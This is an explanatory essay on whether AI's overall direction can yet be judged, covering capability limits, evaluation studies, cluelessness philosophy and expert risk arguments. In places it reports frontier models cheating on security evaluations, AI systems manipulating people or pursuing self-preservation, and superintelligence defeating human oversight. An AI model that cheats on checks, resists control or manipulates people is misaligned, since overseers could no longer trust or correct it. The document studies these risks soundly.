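# Whether AI's direction can be judged yet, and how far an AI system's limits can be known

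## What current AI systems are, and what counts as a limit

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, calculating, planning or recognising a face. Some people expect AI to be a major threat overall, and others expect it to be a major benefit. Other researchers think it is too early to tell, because nobody knows enough about what current systems can and cannot do.

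That last position depends on what "cannot do" means. A chatbot may fail at a task one day and succeed the next with the same model, because someone gave it more time or properly connected it to the files it needed. In that case, we learn very little about the model from the first failure. How often this happens depends on how engineers build and run these systems.

### Building and running a language model

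Most of the argument concerns general-purpose AI, systems that handle many kinds of task. Such a system is usually built around a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers build the model using deep learning, in which they arrange simple processing units in layers and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, whenever the output misses its target. Because nobody writes the model's skills in by hand, developers don't start with a list of them. People find out what a finished model can do largely by trying it.

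The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, describes how AI models are developed. In initial training, or pre-training, a model trains on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but makes a poor assistant. Its abilities depend partly on its training data, so if the data included only a few pages of some language, the model will write that language badly.

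Later training, called post-training, turns the base model into something people can use. Developers give it good answers to imitate and apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever produced a rewarded output. The reward may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Post-training can add skills and also bring out ones the model already had. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes work by Yeo and colleagues in which reinforcement learning drew out error-correcting behaviour already present in the base model. Someone who had tested that base model beforehand might well have concluded that it could not catch its own mistakes.

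A trained model can give better or worse results with the same weights, depending on how much computation it may use to answer. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, and more steps use more computation. A developer can also have the model produce several complete answers and choose among them. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), using this extra computation well can let a smaller model beat a larger one on hard reasoning problems, though the gains depend on the task and the search strategy, and sometimes there are none.

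*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how large they are in practice. It tested six leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Each model received a larger token budget than usual and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When its working text grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. In half of the attempts, the model learned after each submission whether the answer was right.

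| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
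| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 (benchmark's own points) |

The two large gains have margins of error almost as wide as the gains themselves, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The scoring was also generous, because a problem counted as solved if any submission was right, even if the model later changed its answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without, and few users can give a model reliable feedback on every try. Still, tests at the usual budget fairly clearly understated what the models could do on those two benchmarks. The small software gains need a different reading, since evaluators already allow large budgets there and the extension was modest by comparison.

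The remaining component is scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Engineers often call it a harness. Scaffolding is part of the difference between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines models with a chat window, web access and filters. Bad scaffolding can make a good model perform poorly. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) gave one model, GLM 5.1, 350 real software faults to repair. It solved 19.3% of them with a minimal connection between the agent software and the test, and 71.2% with a full connection. With the minimal connection, the test software could not apply 69.1% of the submitted repairs to the code.

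Better-controlled comparisons show that the choice of scaffold often has little effect on accuracy. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds on 45 hard software tasks, each of which would take a person an hour or more. They also repeated the same combinations with nothing changed. Swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and so did repeating a run. Swapping the model mattered far more. Across the three scaffolds, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small model, solved between 10 and 15 of the 45 tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38. There were exceptions, including one model that scored 14 points higher in one scaffold than in another. Similarly, in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), changing the scaffold barely affected accuracy for two of the three models, though one of those two used half as many tokens per solved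 task in one scaffold as in another.

Weaker and older models seem to depend more on their scaffolding. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, scored between 52.8% and 63.7% on a standard software benchmark depending on its scaffolding, according to figures collected in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). In *Three Roles, One Model* (2026), a small model roughly doubled the share of app-based tasks it completed, to 8.9%, when copies of it also summarised and corrected its work. Once the connection works, scaffolding usually shifts a result by some points, but it has not turned a weak model into a strong one.

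### Four meanings of "cannot"

A limit is something an AI system cannot do, but the claim can cover very different ground.

The narrowest kind of limit is that of a tested set-up, where a particular model did not succeed with the instructions, tools and time it was given. The model may still have the ability, just as a student who marks the right answers in the wrong column of a machine-read exam sheet gets a zero but still knows the subject. GLM 5.1's 19.3% is a limit of this kind. A set-up can also make a model look more capable than it is. In early runs where the models had web access, Liu and Han found that 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published repair from the internet, and discarded those runs.

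A failure counts as a limit of the model if no reasonable change of set-up removes it. Someone who never learned Portuguese will not follow a Portuguese radio play, however good the loudspeaker. The small Qwen model's low scores seem to reflect such a limit, since they stayed low across three scaffolds and repeated runs. This is decent evidence, but a different scaffold or further training might still raise the scores.

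Another kind of limit applies to a whole method. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so no mercury thermometer of any size works in colder air, though an alcohol thermometer does. The equivalent claim about AI would be that no network trained by deep learning, whatever its size or data, will ever do some particular thing. The failures of existing models are not enough to establish that claim, because it also covers models that nobody has built.

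The widest kind binds all computation. Anyone who has stared at a frozen screen has wondered whether the program will finish eventually or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can settle this correctly for every program and every input. Faster chips and cleverer training make no difference. But the theorem rules out only a procedure that is right in every case, and a program may still give the right answer in a great many of the cases people care about. (Other results concern tasks that a computer could finish in principle but not in any practical amount of time.)

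People often generalize too far from an AI system's failure. "The chatbot got it wrong" becomes "language models can't do this", and then "machines can't", though each broader claim needs further evidence. A single genuine success by one deep-learning model, however, refutes the claim that deep learning cannot do the task. In testing terms, a success gives a lower bound, meaning that the system can do at least this much. An upper bound, meaning that it can do no more than this, is much harder to establish from a failure, because someone may have missed a better prompt or allowed too little time. Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation.

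### Ability, tendency and effect

A capability is what a system would reliably succeed at under suitable conditions, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. A propensity is what a system tends to do when it could act in several ways. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has an age or gender bias. The system could produce the best allocation but regularly doesn't because of its bias.

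They also give the distinction a mathematical form. More capability never hurts on a task, whereas a tendency can be too weak or too strong. Suppose a system must choose the fuller of two pots, and the red one holds $100. If the blue one holds $101, even a slight fondness for red spoils the choice; if it holds $200, the system can be quite fond of red and still choose correctly. Each task thus has a band of acceptable tendency, from a lower edge $b_l$ to an upper edge $b_u$. For a system whose tendency is $\theta$, the chance of success is proportional to

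$$\sigma(a(\theta - b_l)) \cdot \sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1 and $a$ sets how steep it is. Inside the band both factors are high. Outside it, on either side, one of them drops towards zero. If the upper edge moves off to infinity, the second factor becomes 1 and what remains is a standard formula for capability.

In their experiments, tendencies estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted it better than either did alone. But the researchers had used instructions to push the models towards those tendencies. The result therefore shows that the method can detect induced tendencies, and is weaker evidence about the tendencies models have without such instructions. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the toolkit to more traits, for other researchers to use.

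We cannot predict how a model will behave from how capable it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat on security exercises, and that more capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often. Gray Swan, an AI security startup quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, attributes much cheating to training that rewards models for passing a check, because they may learn to pass without doing the work.

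For AI's effects on people, we also need to distinguish direction from size. Direction is whether the overall effect is mainly harmful or mainly beneficial, and size is how large it is. A town can be certain that a new bypass will change it a great deal without knowing whether the change will be for the better. People can also be sure of the direction and wrong. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment, since overtaken by newer tools, in which experienced programmers believed AI was speeding them up on complex tasks when it was slowing them down by 19%. That narrow effect could be measured by timing the work, but AI's overall effect on people can't be measured that way.

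### AI in December 2026

AI is strongest in mathematics and software. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. He had produced it with the company's model Claude, and independent experts confirmed it by computer the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) counts it as the latest of hundreds of long-standing problems solved with AI since September. In software, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 93% to 95% of 391 repair tasks of a more ordinary kind in Liu and Han's October results. Performance is uneven elsewhere, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raised the possibility that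 such skill does not carry far beyond mathematics and code. Models can also behave oddly in software work. A November review quoted by Willison (2026) praised OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for managing a team of helper programs, but described it stalling two hours into a job to ask its user an unintelligible question about a file name. Methods of alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend, also remain imperfect. In Gray Swan's own tests, published in early December, the share of runs in which a model cheated ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

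## The argument that it is too early to judge

People who decline to call AI a threat or a benefit rarely set out their argument in full. It has four steps:

1. AI's direction, harmful or beneficial, depends on what AI systems will be able and unable to do. (See "Whether knowing the limits would reveal the direction".)
2. Researchers do not know those limits well enough. (See "Whether tests can show what a system cannot do", "What mathematics says about the limits of AI" and "How earlier claims about AI's limits have held up".)
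3. One should not judge a matter while ignorant of what it depends on. (See "Why others think a judgement is already possible" and "Whether trends and expert forecasts can fill the gap".)
4. So nobody should judge AI's direction yet.

Step 1 is at least partly true, because a system's limits restrict both the good and the harm it can do, such as designing a drug that cures people or breaking into a hospital's network and shutting the hospital down. But laws, companies and users also affect what happens, and test results can fail to predict harm in real use (the evaluation gap). For the argument to work, the limits must therefore matter enough to change the verdict. They must also apply to a whole method, or at least to the models people will build next, because one model's failure in one set-up in 2026 is little evidence of what models will be able to do in 2030.

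Step 3 is false if taken literally. An insurer can set a sensible premium without knowing which of 10,000 houses will burn down this year. A more defensible version is that one should not judge when the missing facts could reverse the answer and nothing else one knows makes either answer much more likely. "Well enough" in step 2 then has to mean well enough to tell which answer is right. The argument therefore has to show that the facts that decide the answer are unknown, and not only that a great deal about AI is unknown, which hardly anyone disputes.

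### How much the argument could establish

People also draw conclusions of quite different strength from it:

- No confident probability. Someone may lean towards expecting benefit, say, but can't defend a firm figure.
- No leaning. Nobody can say even whether a good or a bad outcome is likelier.
- No grounds for action. Since nobody knows the direction, nobody has a reason to restrict AI, promote it or prepare for it.

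Someone with no leaning either way, and so no confident probability, can still have grounds for action. Suppose a walker finds an unfamiliar mushroom and has no idea whether it is edible. The walker still has an excellent reason not to eat it, because a free meal is a small benefit and liver failure is a grave harm. If poisoning is a thousand times as bad as the meal is good, eating makes sense only when the chance of poison is below about one in a thousand, and the walker doesn't know that it is.

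Some AI companies have already acted on this kind of reasoning. According to Bengio and colleagues, several added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, although the companies had not established that the models could do this.

Doing nothing is also a choice, because other people keep building AI in the meantime. It may be the right choice, and the economist Robin Hanson has argued for waiting. But not knowing AI's direction isn't enough to justify waiting. That requires comparing the drawbacks of acting early with those of acting late, as does any answer to the evidence dilemma (see "What evidence would be needed, and how to act before it arrives").

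### Who has argued this way

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave a well-known early version of this argument. Garling (2015), in *Why ‘Deep Learning’ Is a Mandate for Humans, Not Just Machines*, asked him for the most valid reason to worry about destructive AI. Ng replied that "the future is so uncertain" and that he didn't know what would happen in five years. He allowed that a computer might turn evil hundreds of years from now, but said he didn't worry about that for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody had yet set foot. Fortune (2016) reported that he told a conference a year later that he didn't object to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one.

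Ng argued from ignorance about AI's future to inaction, and that step needs the most support. His remarks also don't fit together very well. Someone who cannot see five years ahead cannot reliably say that a danger is centuries away. He also didn't treat all of AI's future as unknowable, since he predicted at the same conference that robots would take people's jobs.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of arguments against worrying about AI, replies that we may be able to prepare for something even if it is hard to predict. It also quotes a response to the Mars comparison, that people are already putting huge resources into more capable AI, so a closer parallel would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe. The survey treats the doubts it covers as mistakes from the outset, so it is hardly neutral, but its point about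 preparation is right.

In 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers made a more careful version of this argument in the magazine *Noema*. They argued that the unknowns grow exponentially as a forecast reaches further ahead, which makes it impractical to plan around distant scenarios. They wanted regulators to concentrate on harms such as mass surveillance and disinformation. That is a proposal about priorities, and it is compatible with having grounds for action.

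Yet Richards and colleagues also called human extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. They reasoned that AI systems depend on people for energy, chips and raw materials, and that any route to a fully automated economy would be long and would give people many chances to step in. These may be good reasons, but they amount to a forecast of what AI will remain unable to do. Richards and colleagues could fairly answer that broad facts about supply chains are easier to foresee than the details of future systems, but anyone else making a forecast, including people who expect disaster, could give the same kind of answer.

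One of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference of AI researchers, is that, without a consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Conn (2017), in *How Smart Can AI Get?*, interprets this as a reason to assume, for now, that there are no upper limits. That is a different and much bolder claim, because not knowing where a limit lies is no reason to believe that there isn't one.

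People can still plan for the worst case without believing in it. Roman Yampolskiy, co-author of the survey above, recommended this to Conn and compared it to cryptography, where designers assume the strongest possible attacker. If the worst-case assumption turned out wrong, he said, people would still be in great shape. That is true only if the preparations require few resources and don't hold back much that is useful.

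The researchers Conn interviewed broadly agreed that one should not assume upper limits, but for very different reasons. Yampolskiy had dangers in mind. Guruduth Banavar of IBM didn't want artificial limits on how advanced AI could become, and his colleague Francesca Rossi saw no limit to how far AI could improve people's lives. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed out of scientific caution but worried that the principle would distract people from job losses and terrorism. People with opposite hopes and fears could all sign the principle because it concerns how large AI's effect might be, not its direction.

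### Carlini's wide margins

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher then about to join Anthropic, made the fullest recent case for uncertainty in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025). He wrote that he would not be surprised if language models surpassed human experts at most or all economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if they merely became cheaper and somewhat better. He called neither extreme likely and expected something in between, but thought it a mistake to rule out either.

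His main reason is the difficulty of finding an upper bound. Nobody can reach the moon by building taller towers or by switching to hot-air balloons, and physics explains why. Nobody has found a comparable law for language models. What people have offered are lines that they expect the models never to cross, and Carlini went through four of them:

- Models cannot learn from a few examples. OpenAI's o3 had already solved visual puzzles from fewer than four examples each, though at great expense.
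- Models cannot do better than their training data. Language models trained on the games of weak chess players had gone on to play better than any of those players.
- Models cannot reason beyond a fixed number of steps. They do perform a fixed amount of computation for each token, but a chain of thought spreads a problem over many tokens.
- Models cannot produce new knowledge. Carlini thought this might be a barrier that models would not cross, though he found it hard to state precisely, since most new ideas combine old ones.

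The Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which International Business Times reported 20 months later, crossed that last line too.

Carlini was just as doubtful about extending the trend upwards. NASA's share of the US federal budget grew tenfold in the three years after 1958 and fourfold in the next four, and someone watching in the 1960s might reasonably have expected a base on the moon. Then funding fell, and the landings stopped in 1972. Language models had also improved largely through heavier spending, which could stop for reasons unrelated to computer science. He still believed that some fundamental obstacle would get in the way of exponential growth, though he admitted that he had no evidence for it and did not know what it would be. He had also underestimated language models before, regarding them from about 2018 to 2021 as toys with no practical use.

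This is an argument for modest confidence, but Carlini still gave probabilities. He invited sceptics to write down simple tasks they thought no model would manage soon, and put the chance that the models would win at about 70%. He left the risks for a later essay, so his argument supports step 2 but doesn't by itself establish anything about AI's direction.

A plateau beginning in 2025 was a reasonable possibility when he wrote, but it is very hard to reconcile with the mathematics of autumn 2026. The lower bound on what language models can do has risen a long way since he wrote, and there is still no agreed upper bound.

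Bengio and colleagues describe a similar range of outcomes for general-purpose AI up to 2030. Progress could slow or stop because data or energy runs short, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes their finding that the trajectory remains "deeply uncertain". This carries some weight because more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, guided the work. But the uncertainty Bengio and colleagues describe is mostly about how far and how fast AI will advance. They concentrated on risks from the most capable systems, so they did not try to weigh all the harms against all the benefits.

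### Cluelessness

Philosophers developed a more general form of the argument without AI in mind. In 2000, James Lenman used it against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. He argued that nobody can know which act that is. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* explain, many acts affect which people come to exist, those people affect others, and so on for centuries, so the foreseeable consequences are a tiny part of the actual ones. If consequentialism were true, it would be almost impossible to tell whether even Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. Since we can tell, Lenman concluded that consequentialism is false, not that people should stop judging.

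Greaves (2016) accepts much of this view in *Cluelessness*. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them may conceive a different child that night as a result. The difference between that child's life and the life of the child who would otherwise have been born will probably matter more than one safe crossing.

It is tempting to suppose that such effects cancel out over time, but they don't. Imagine tossing a fair coin $n$ times and stepping a metre east for heads and a metre west for tails. If $S_n$ is your final position, then

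$$E[S_n] = 0, \qquad E|S_n| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}$$

where $E$ stands for the average over many repetitions. After 10,000 tosses the average position is the starting point, but the average distance from it is about 80 metres. In the same way, the unseen effects of helping the old lady probably add up to something large.

The unforeseeable effects of helping someone need not affect the decision, because you have no more reason to expect them to be good than bad. Helping her could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but not helping her could just as plausibly do so. Greaves concludes that the two possibilities should get equal probability and so cancel out in the expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. She calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

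She worries about complex cluelessness, in which we have specific reasons to think that one act's long-run effects will be much better than another's, other specific reasons to think they will be much worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Her example is a charity that hands out bed nets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which changes the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments on both sides about whether a larger population is good. Because these arguments differ in kind, we have no grounds for assuming they cancel out.

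AI's direction looks much more like the bed-net case than the old-lady case. The reasons to expect benefit include faster medical research, and the reasons to expect harm include cyberattacks and weapons. Nobody has a common scale for weighing the benefits against the harms, and greater capability could increase both. If so, the argument from ignorance is at its most serious here. However, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases and finds cluelessness more troubling than Greaves does.

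### Even odds and a wide range

Someone with no idea of AI's direction might be inclined to treat harmful and beneficial outcomes as equally likely, and so put the chance of a beneficial outcome at 0.5. That figure depends on how they list the possibilities. Greaves gives the example of a book that someone is about to take from a shelf. If the options are "red" and "not red", equal treatment gives red a chance of one half. If the options are ten separate colours, it gives red one tenth. Similarly, adding "roughly neutral" to "harmful" and "beneficial" lowers the chance of each from one half to one third.

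The alternative is to use a range of credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes how a person's beliefs can correspond to a set of probabilities instead of a single one, like a committee whose members each have a definite opinion. A range from 0.1 to 0.9 means that the evidence excludes none of the opinions in between. The philosopher James Joyce, quoted in Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), holds that a range is the proper response to ambiguous or incomplete evidence, even when the evidence is equally ambiguous on both sides.

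A bet shows the practical difference. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if AI's direction turns out beneficial and nothing if it turns out harmful. Suppose also that someone could settle the question fairly. If your credence that the direction is beneficial is $p$, the ticket is worth $10p$ dollars to you.

| Price | Credence of 0.5 (ticket worth $5) | Range of 0.1 to 0.9 (worth $1 to $9) |
|---|---|---|
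| $0.50 | Buy | Buy |
| $4 | Buy | No verdict |
| $6 | Do not buy | No verdict |
| $9.50 | Do not buy | Do not buy |

At $5, the person with a credence of 0.5 is indifferent, and a discount of one cent would be reason enough to buy. At $4, that person expects to gain a dollar, while the expected result for the person with the range is anywhere from a loss of $3 to a gain of $5. Even a discount of a dollar brings the second person no closer to a decision, so having a wide range is a different state of mind from thinking the odds are even.

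Greaves considers what one may do when neither option is better at every probability in the range. On a liberal rule, an option is acceptable unless another is better at every probability in the range, so both buying and declining are acceptable. On a restrictive rule, an option is unacceptable if another is better at any probability in the range, so neither is acceptable. A third possibility is that there is no fact about whether buying is acceptable. She tentatively suggests that this best captures the discomfort people feel when they are clueless.

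Elga thinks that credences should be precise, because a person who uses ranges can turn down a sure gain. A person might be offered two $4 tickets, one that pays $10 if AI turns out harmful and one that pays $10 if it doesn't. Buying both costs $8 and guarantees $10. Yet if the tickets are offered one at a time, someone with the range from 0.1 to 0.9 may, on the liberal rule, decline each of them and miss a sure $2 profit. Offered both at once, the same person would see that the pair is profitable at every probability in the range. This is a real drawback of using ranges, though perhaps a smaller one than having to invent a precise figure for something as poorly understood as AI's direction.

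Ranges also help show why not knowing AI's direction need not prevent action. Suppose a precaution costs $c$ and would avert a loss of $L$ if AI turned out harmful. It is worth taking when the credence in harm is above $c/L$. If it costs 1 and would avert a loss of 50, the threshold is 0.02, so it is worth taking at every credence from 0.1 to 0.9. If it costs 20, the threshold is 0.4, which falls inside that range, so the range doesn't settle whether to take it. Real precautions are harder to assess because they may not work or may hold back benefits, but a wide range can still settle some decisions about them.

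### What ignorance does not cancel

The main reply to the cluelessness argument is that ignorance of details need not cancel out what we do know. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes argue against Lenman that a human life does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake. Chappell (2023) defends a similar position in *The cluelessness objection*. On this view, saving a child is worth just as much however large the unknown effects may be.

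In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) adds a statistical version of the argument: certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even though nobody can trace the results of each act. In *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, Mason (2004) argues that no practical reasoning would work unless we could treat unforeseeable effects as cancelling out, although she thinks we cannot prove that they do.

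Everyday decisions give the reply some support. Greaves points out that choosing a career, having children and raising taxes to pay for schools all involve strong reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people decide anyway, and she regards someone who is paralysed by every such choice as unwell rather than unusually rational.

Particular uses of AI can be judged well on present evidence. If a hospital finds that a system helps its doctors miss fewer tumours, that remains a good reason to use it, however AI develops later. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI for scams and blackmail as well documented, and the police can investigate such crimes without knowing AI's ultimate limits.

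This reply works less well for direction, which depends on the total of AI's effects. We cannot tell from the known benefits and harms whether that total is positive or negative, because the unknown effects may be larger than both and may not be random. The reply defeats the claim that we have no grounds for action, but a person could accept all of it and still not lean either way about AI overall. To lean one way, they would need to know something that bears on the total itself, such as whether people can keep control of systems more capable than themselves.

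## Why others think a judgement is already possible

Anyone who judges AI's direction today needs to know something that outweighs their ignorance of its limits. Yoshua Bengio, who fears grave harm, points to what people do with powerful tools and to how hard it is to control an AI system's aims. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect changes that people can manage, because societies adopted earlier technologies slowly. Mark Fisher and John Severini take neither side and think the disagreement is mostly about history.

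### Bengio's case for a grave threat

Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal whose work helped found modern deep learning, once thought it was too early to worry. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, written after GPT-4 came out in 2023, he explains that ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind. He had expected superhuman AI, meaning systems that outperform people on a vast array of tasks, in 20 to 100 years, but he shortened his estimate to 5 to 20 years.

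He doesn't claim to know that a catastrophe is coming. He accepts that researchers may yet hit an unforeseen obstacle, but says nobody can count on that while companies spend billions of dollars trying to overcome the known ones. He calls his attitude "agnostic prudence". A few people with terrible aims would be enough to do great harm, and nobody knows how to guarantee that a system adopts the goals its developers intend. It might understand what people want and still not do it. It also wouldn't have to beat people at everything, since a system that was good only with language could manipulate people or pay them to act for it.

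He replies to the argument from ignorance that "uncertain" doesn't mean "unlikely". He thinks that if a scenario is broadly plausible but its details are unclear, people should work out the details and prepare, as they do for pandemics whose timing they can't predict.

To organise the disagreement, Bengio offers a formula for the probability of catastrophe:

$$P_A \times \bigl(1-(1-P_B)(1-P_C)\bigr) \times (1-P_D)$$

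Each term is the probability of one statement, on the assumption that regulation does not change in any relevant way:

- $P_A$: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- $P_B$: if A is true, someone will deliberately give such a system a goal that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
- $P_C$: if A is true, someone will instruct such a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance with a strong goal of preserving itself.
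- $P_D$: even if A happens and then B or C does, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The chance that neither B nor C happens is $(1-P_B)(1-P_C)$, so the chance that at least one does is 1 minus that product. Bengio multiplies this by the chance that such systems are available and by the chance that the defences fail. He treats B and C as independent once A is true, which makes little difference because, at 0.1 each, the chance of at least one is between 0.1 and 0.2 however they are related, and the formula gives 0.19.

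A high value is favourable for $P_D$ but unfavourable for all the others, so the extreme results come from setting $P_D$ at the opposite end of its range from the rest.

| $P_A$, $P_B$ and $P_C$ | $P_D$ | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.017 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.089 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 |

The highest result is more than 400 times the lowest. Bengio leaves readers to choose their own numbers and suggests averaging many experts' answers. People can use the formula to separate the questions they need to argue about, but not to answer them.

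The formula does help to show how much depends on AI's limits, because only $P_A$ is directly about what AI systems can do. $P_B$ is about people, $P_C$ is partly about propensity, and $P_D$ is about defences as well as the systems they must withstand. If researchers established that A was certain, the result could still be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.89, with each of the other terms between 0.1 and 0.9. If they established that A was impossible, the result would be zero. So knowing the limits would settle this question only if they turned out to be low. The proofs of autumn 2026 are a good reason to raise $P_A$, although mathematics and software are some way short of a vast array of tasks.

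Policy could also change the answer. Bengio notes that restricting access to such systems by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. If everyone with access is equally likely to cause trouble, independently of everyone else, a 1,000-fold cut in their number lowers the middle term of the formula about 900-fold when $P_B$ and $P_C$ start at 0.1, and about 215-fold when they start at 0.9.

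Narayanan and Kapoor object to all numbers of this kind. In a 2024 essay that they list in *At a glance*, they call probabilities of AI extinction too unreliable to inform policy and complain of "pseudo-quantification". The middling row of the table supports them. Someone with no idea about any of the four statements might write 0.5 each time and get 0.19, which looks like a finding. If Bengio had split A into two questions, one about know-how and one about price, the same person would have got 0.09.

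Bengio can accept most of this and still have reason to act. According to Fortune (2025), he has said that some outcomes are so bad that even a 1% chance of them is unacceptable, and only the first row of the table is below 1%. But the same rule can also count against precautions, since critics worry that fear of extinction could lead governments to build a surveillance state, and Bengio agrees that people must work hard to avoid that. His case is strong enough to justify preparing, but it doesn't establish AI's direction, because the formula leaves out benefits and a one-in-five chance of catastrophe leaves a four-in-five chance of something else.

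Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reports that Bengio's optimism later rose "by a big margin" within a year because of research at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded. He wants to build a "Scientist AI" that gives honest, probabilistic answers about the world and has no goals of its own. It could also watch over AI agents, systems that act for their users. If it worked, it would lower $P_C$ and raise $P_D$. It would do less about $P_B$, and Bengio says that the wrong people could misuse it. He had also pointed out in the *FAQ* that it would not be hard to turn a goal-free system into an agent by wrapping software around it. Still, his outlook changed a great deal without anyone discovering a new limit on AI.

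### The case for near-certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, are far more confident than Bengio. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In their view, developers train these systems without designing their aims, so a system can behave well in training and still pursue different aims later. A system far more capable than people could then achieve those aims despite human opposition, and people would have no second chance to build it safely.

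They don't need to know in detail what such a system could do. Yudkowsky has long compared the situation to playing chess against a much stronger opponent: you can't predict their moves, but you can predict that they will win. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks we can't judge anything without knowing the details. But chess players know that their opponent wants to checkmate them, and the comparison doesn't help settle the dispute over whether a superintelligence's aims would conflict with human survival. The book's claim also applies only if someone builds a superintelligence.

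In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) gave one of the more careful replies to arguments like these. Speaking to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, he asked whether AI deserved the priority many of them gave it. He fully expected AI to change the world, but argued that people can't necessarily influence how a large change turns out. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted the Industrial Revolution to go well for people today could probably have done very little to help.

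Garfinkel then went through three more specific worries:

- **Instability.** AI might make war between great powers more likely. He found this plausible and important, but so little researched that nobody could say whether AI would be destabilising.
- **Lock-in.** Early decisions about AI might become permanent. He could think of few human choices that had lasted for many centuries, apart from those behind the major religions, and doubted that people could tell in advance what would be worth fixing in place.
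- **Accidents.** A powerful system might pursue a badly chosen goal. The published scenarios usually had one system leap far ahead of all others and only then receive a goal, whereas developers in 2018 tended to shape a system's behaviour as it became more capable.

He also doubted that the subtlety of human preferences was such an obstacle, because machines had already learned to recognise faces even though nobody can specify precisely what a face looks like. He concluded that the published arguments were not decisive. He was still fairly optimistic about work on AI safety and governance, partly because he thought fewer than a hundred people in the world were doing it with the very long term in mind.

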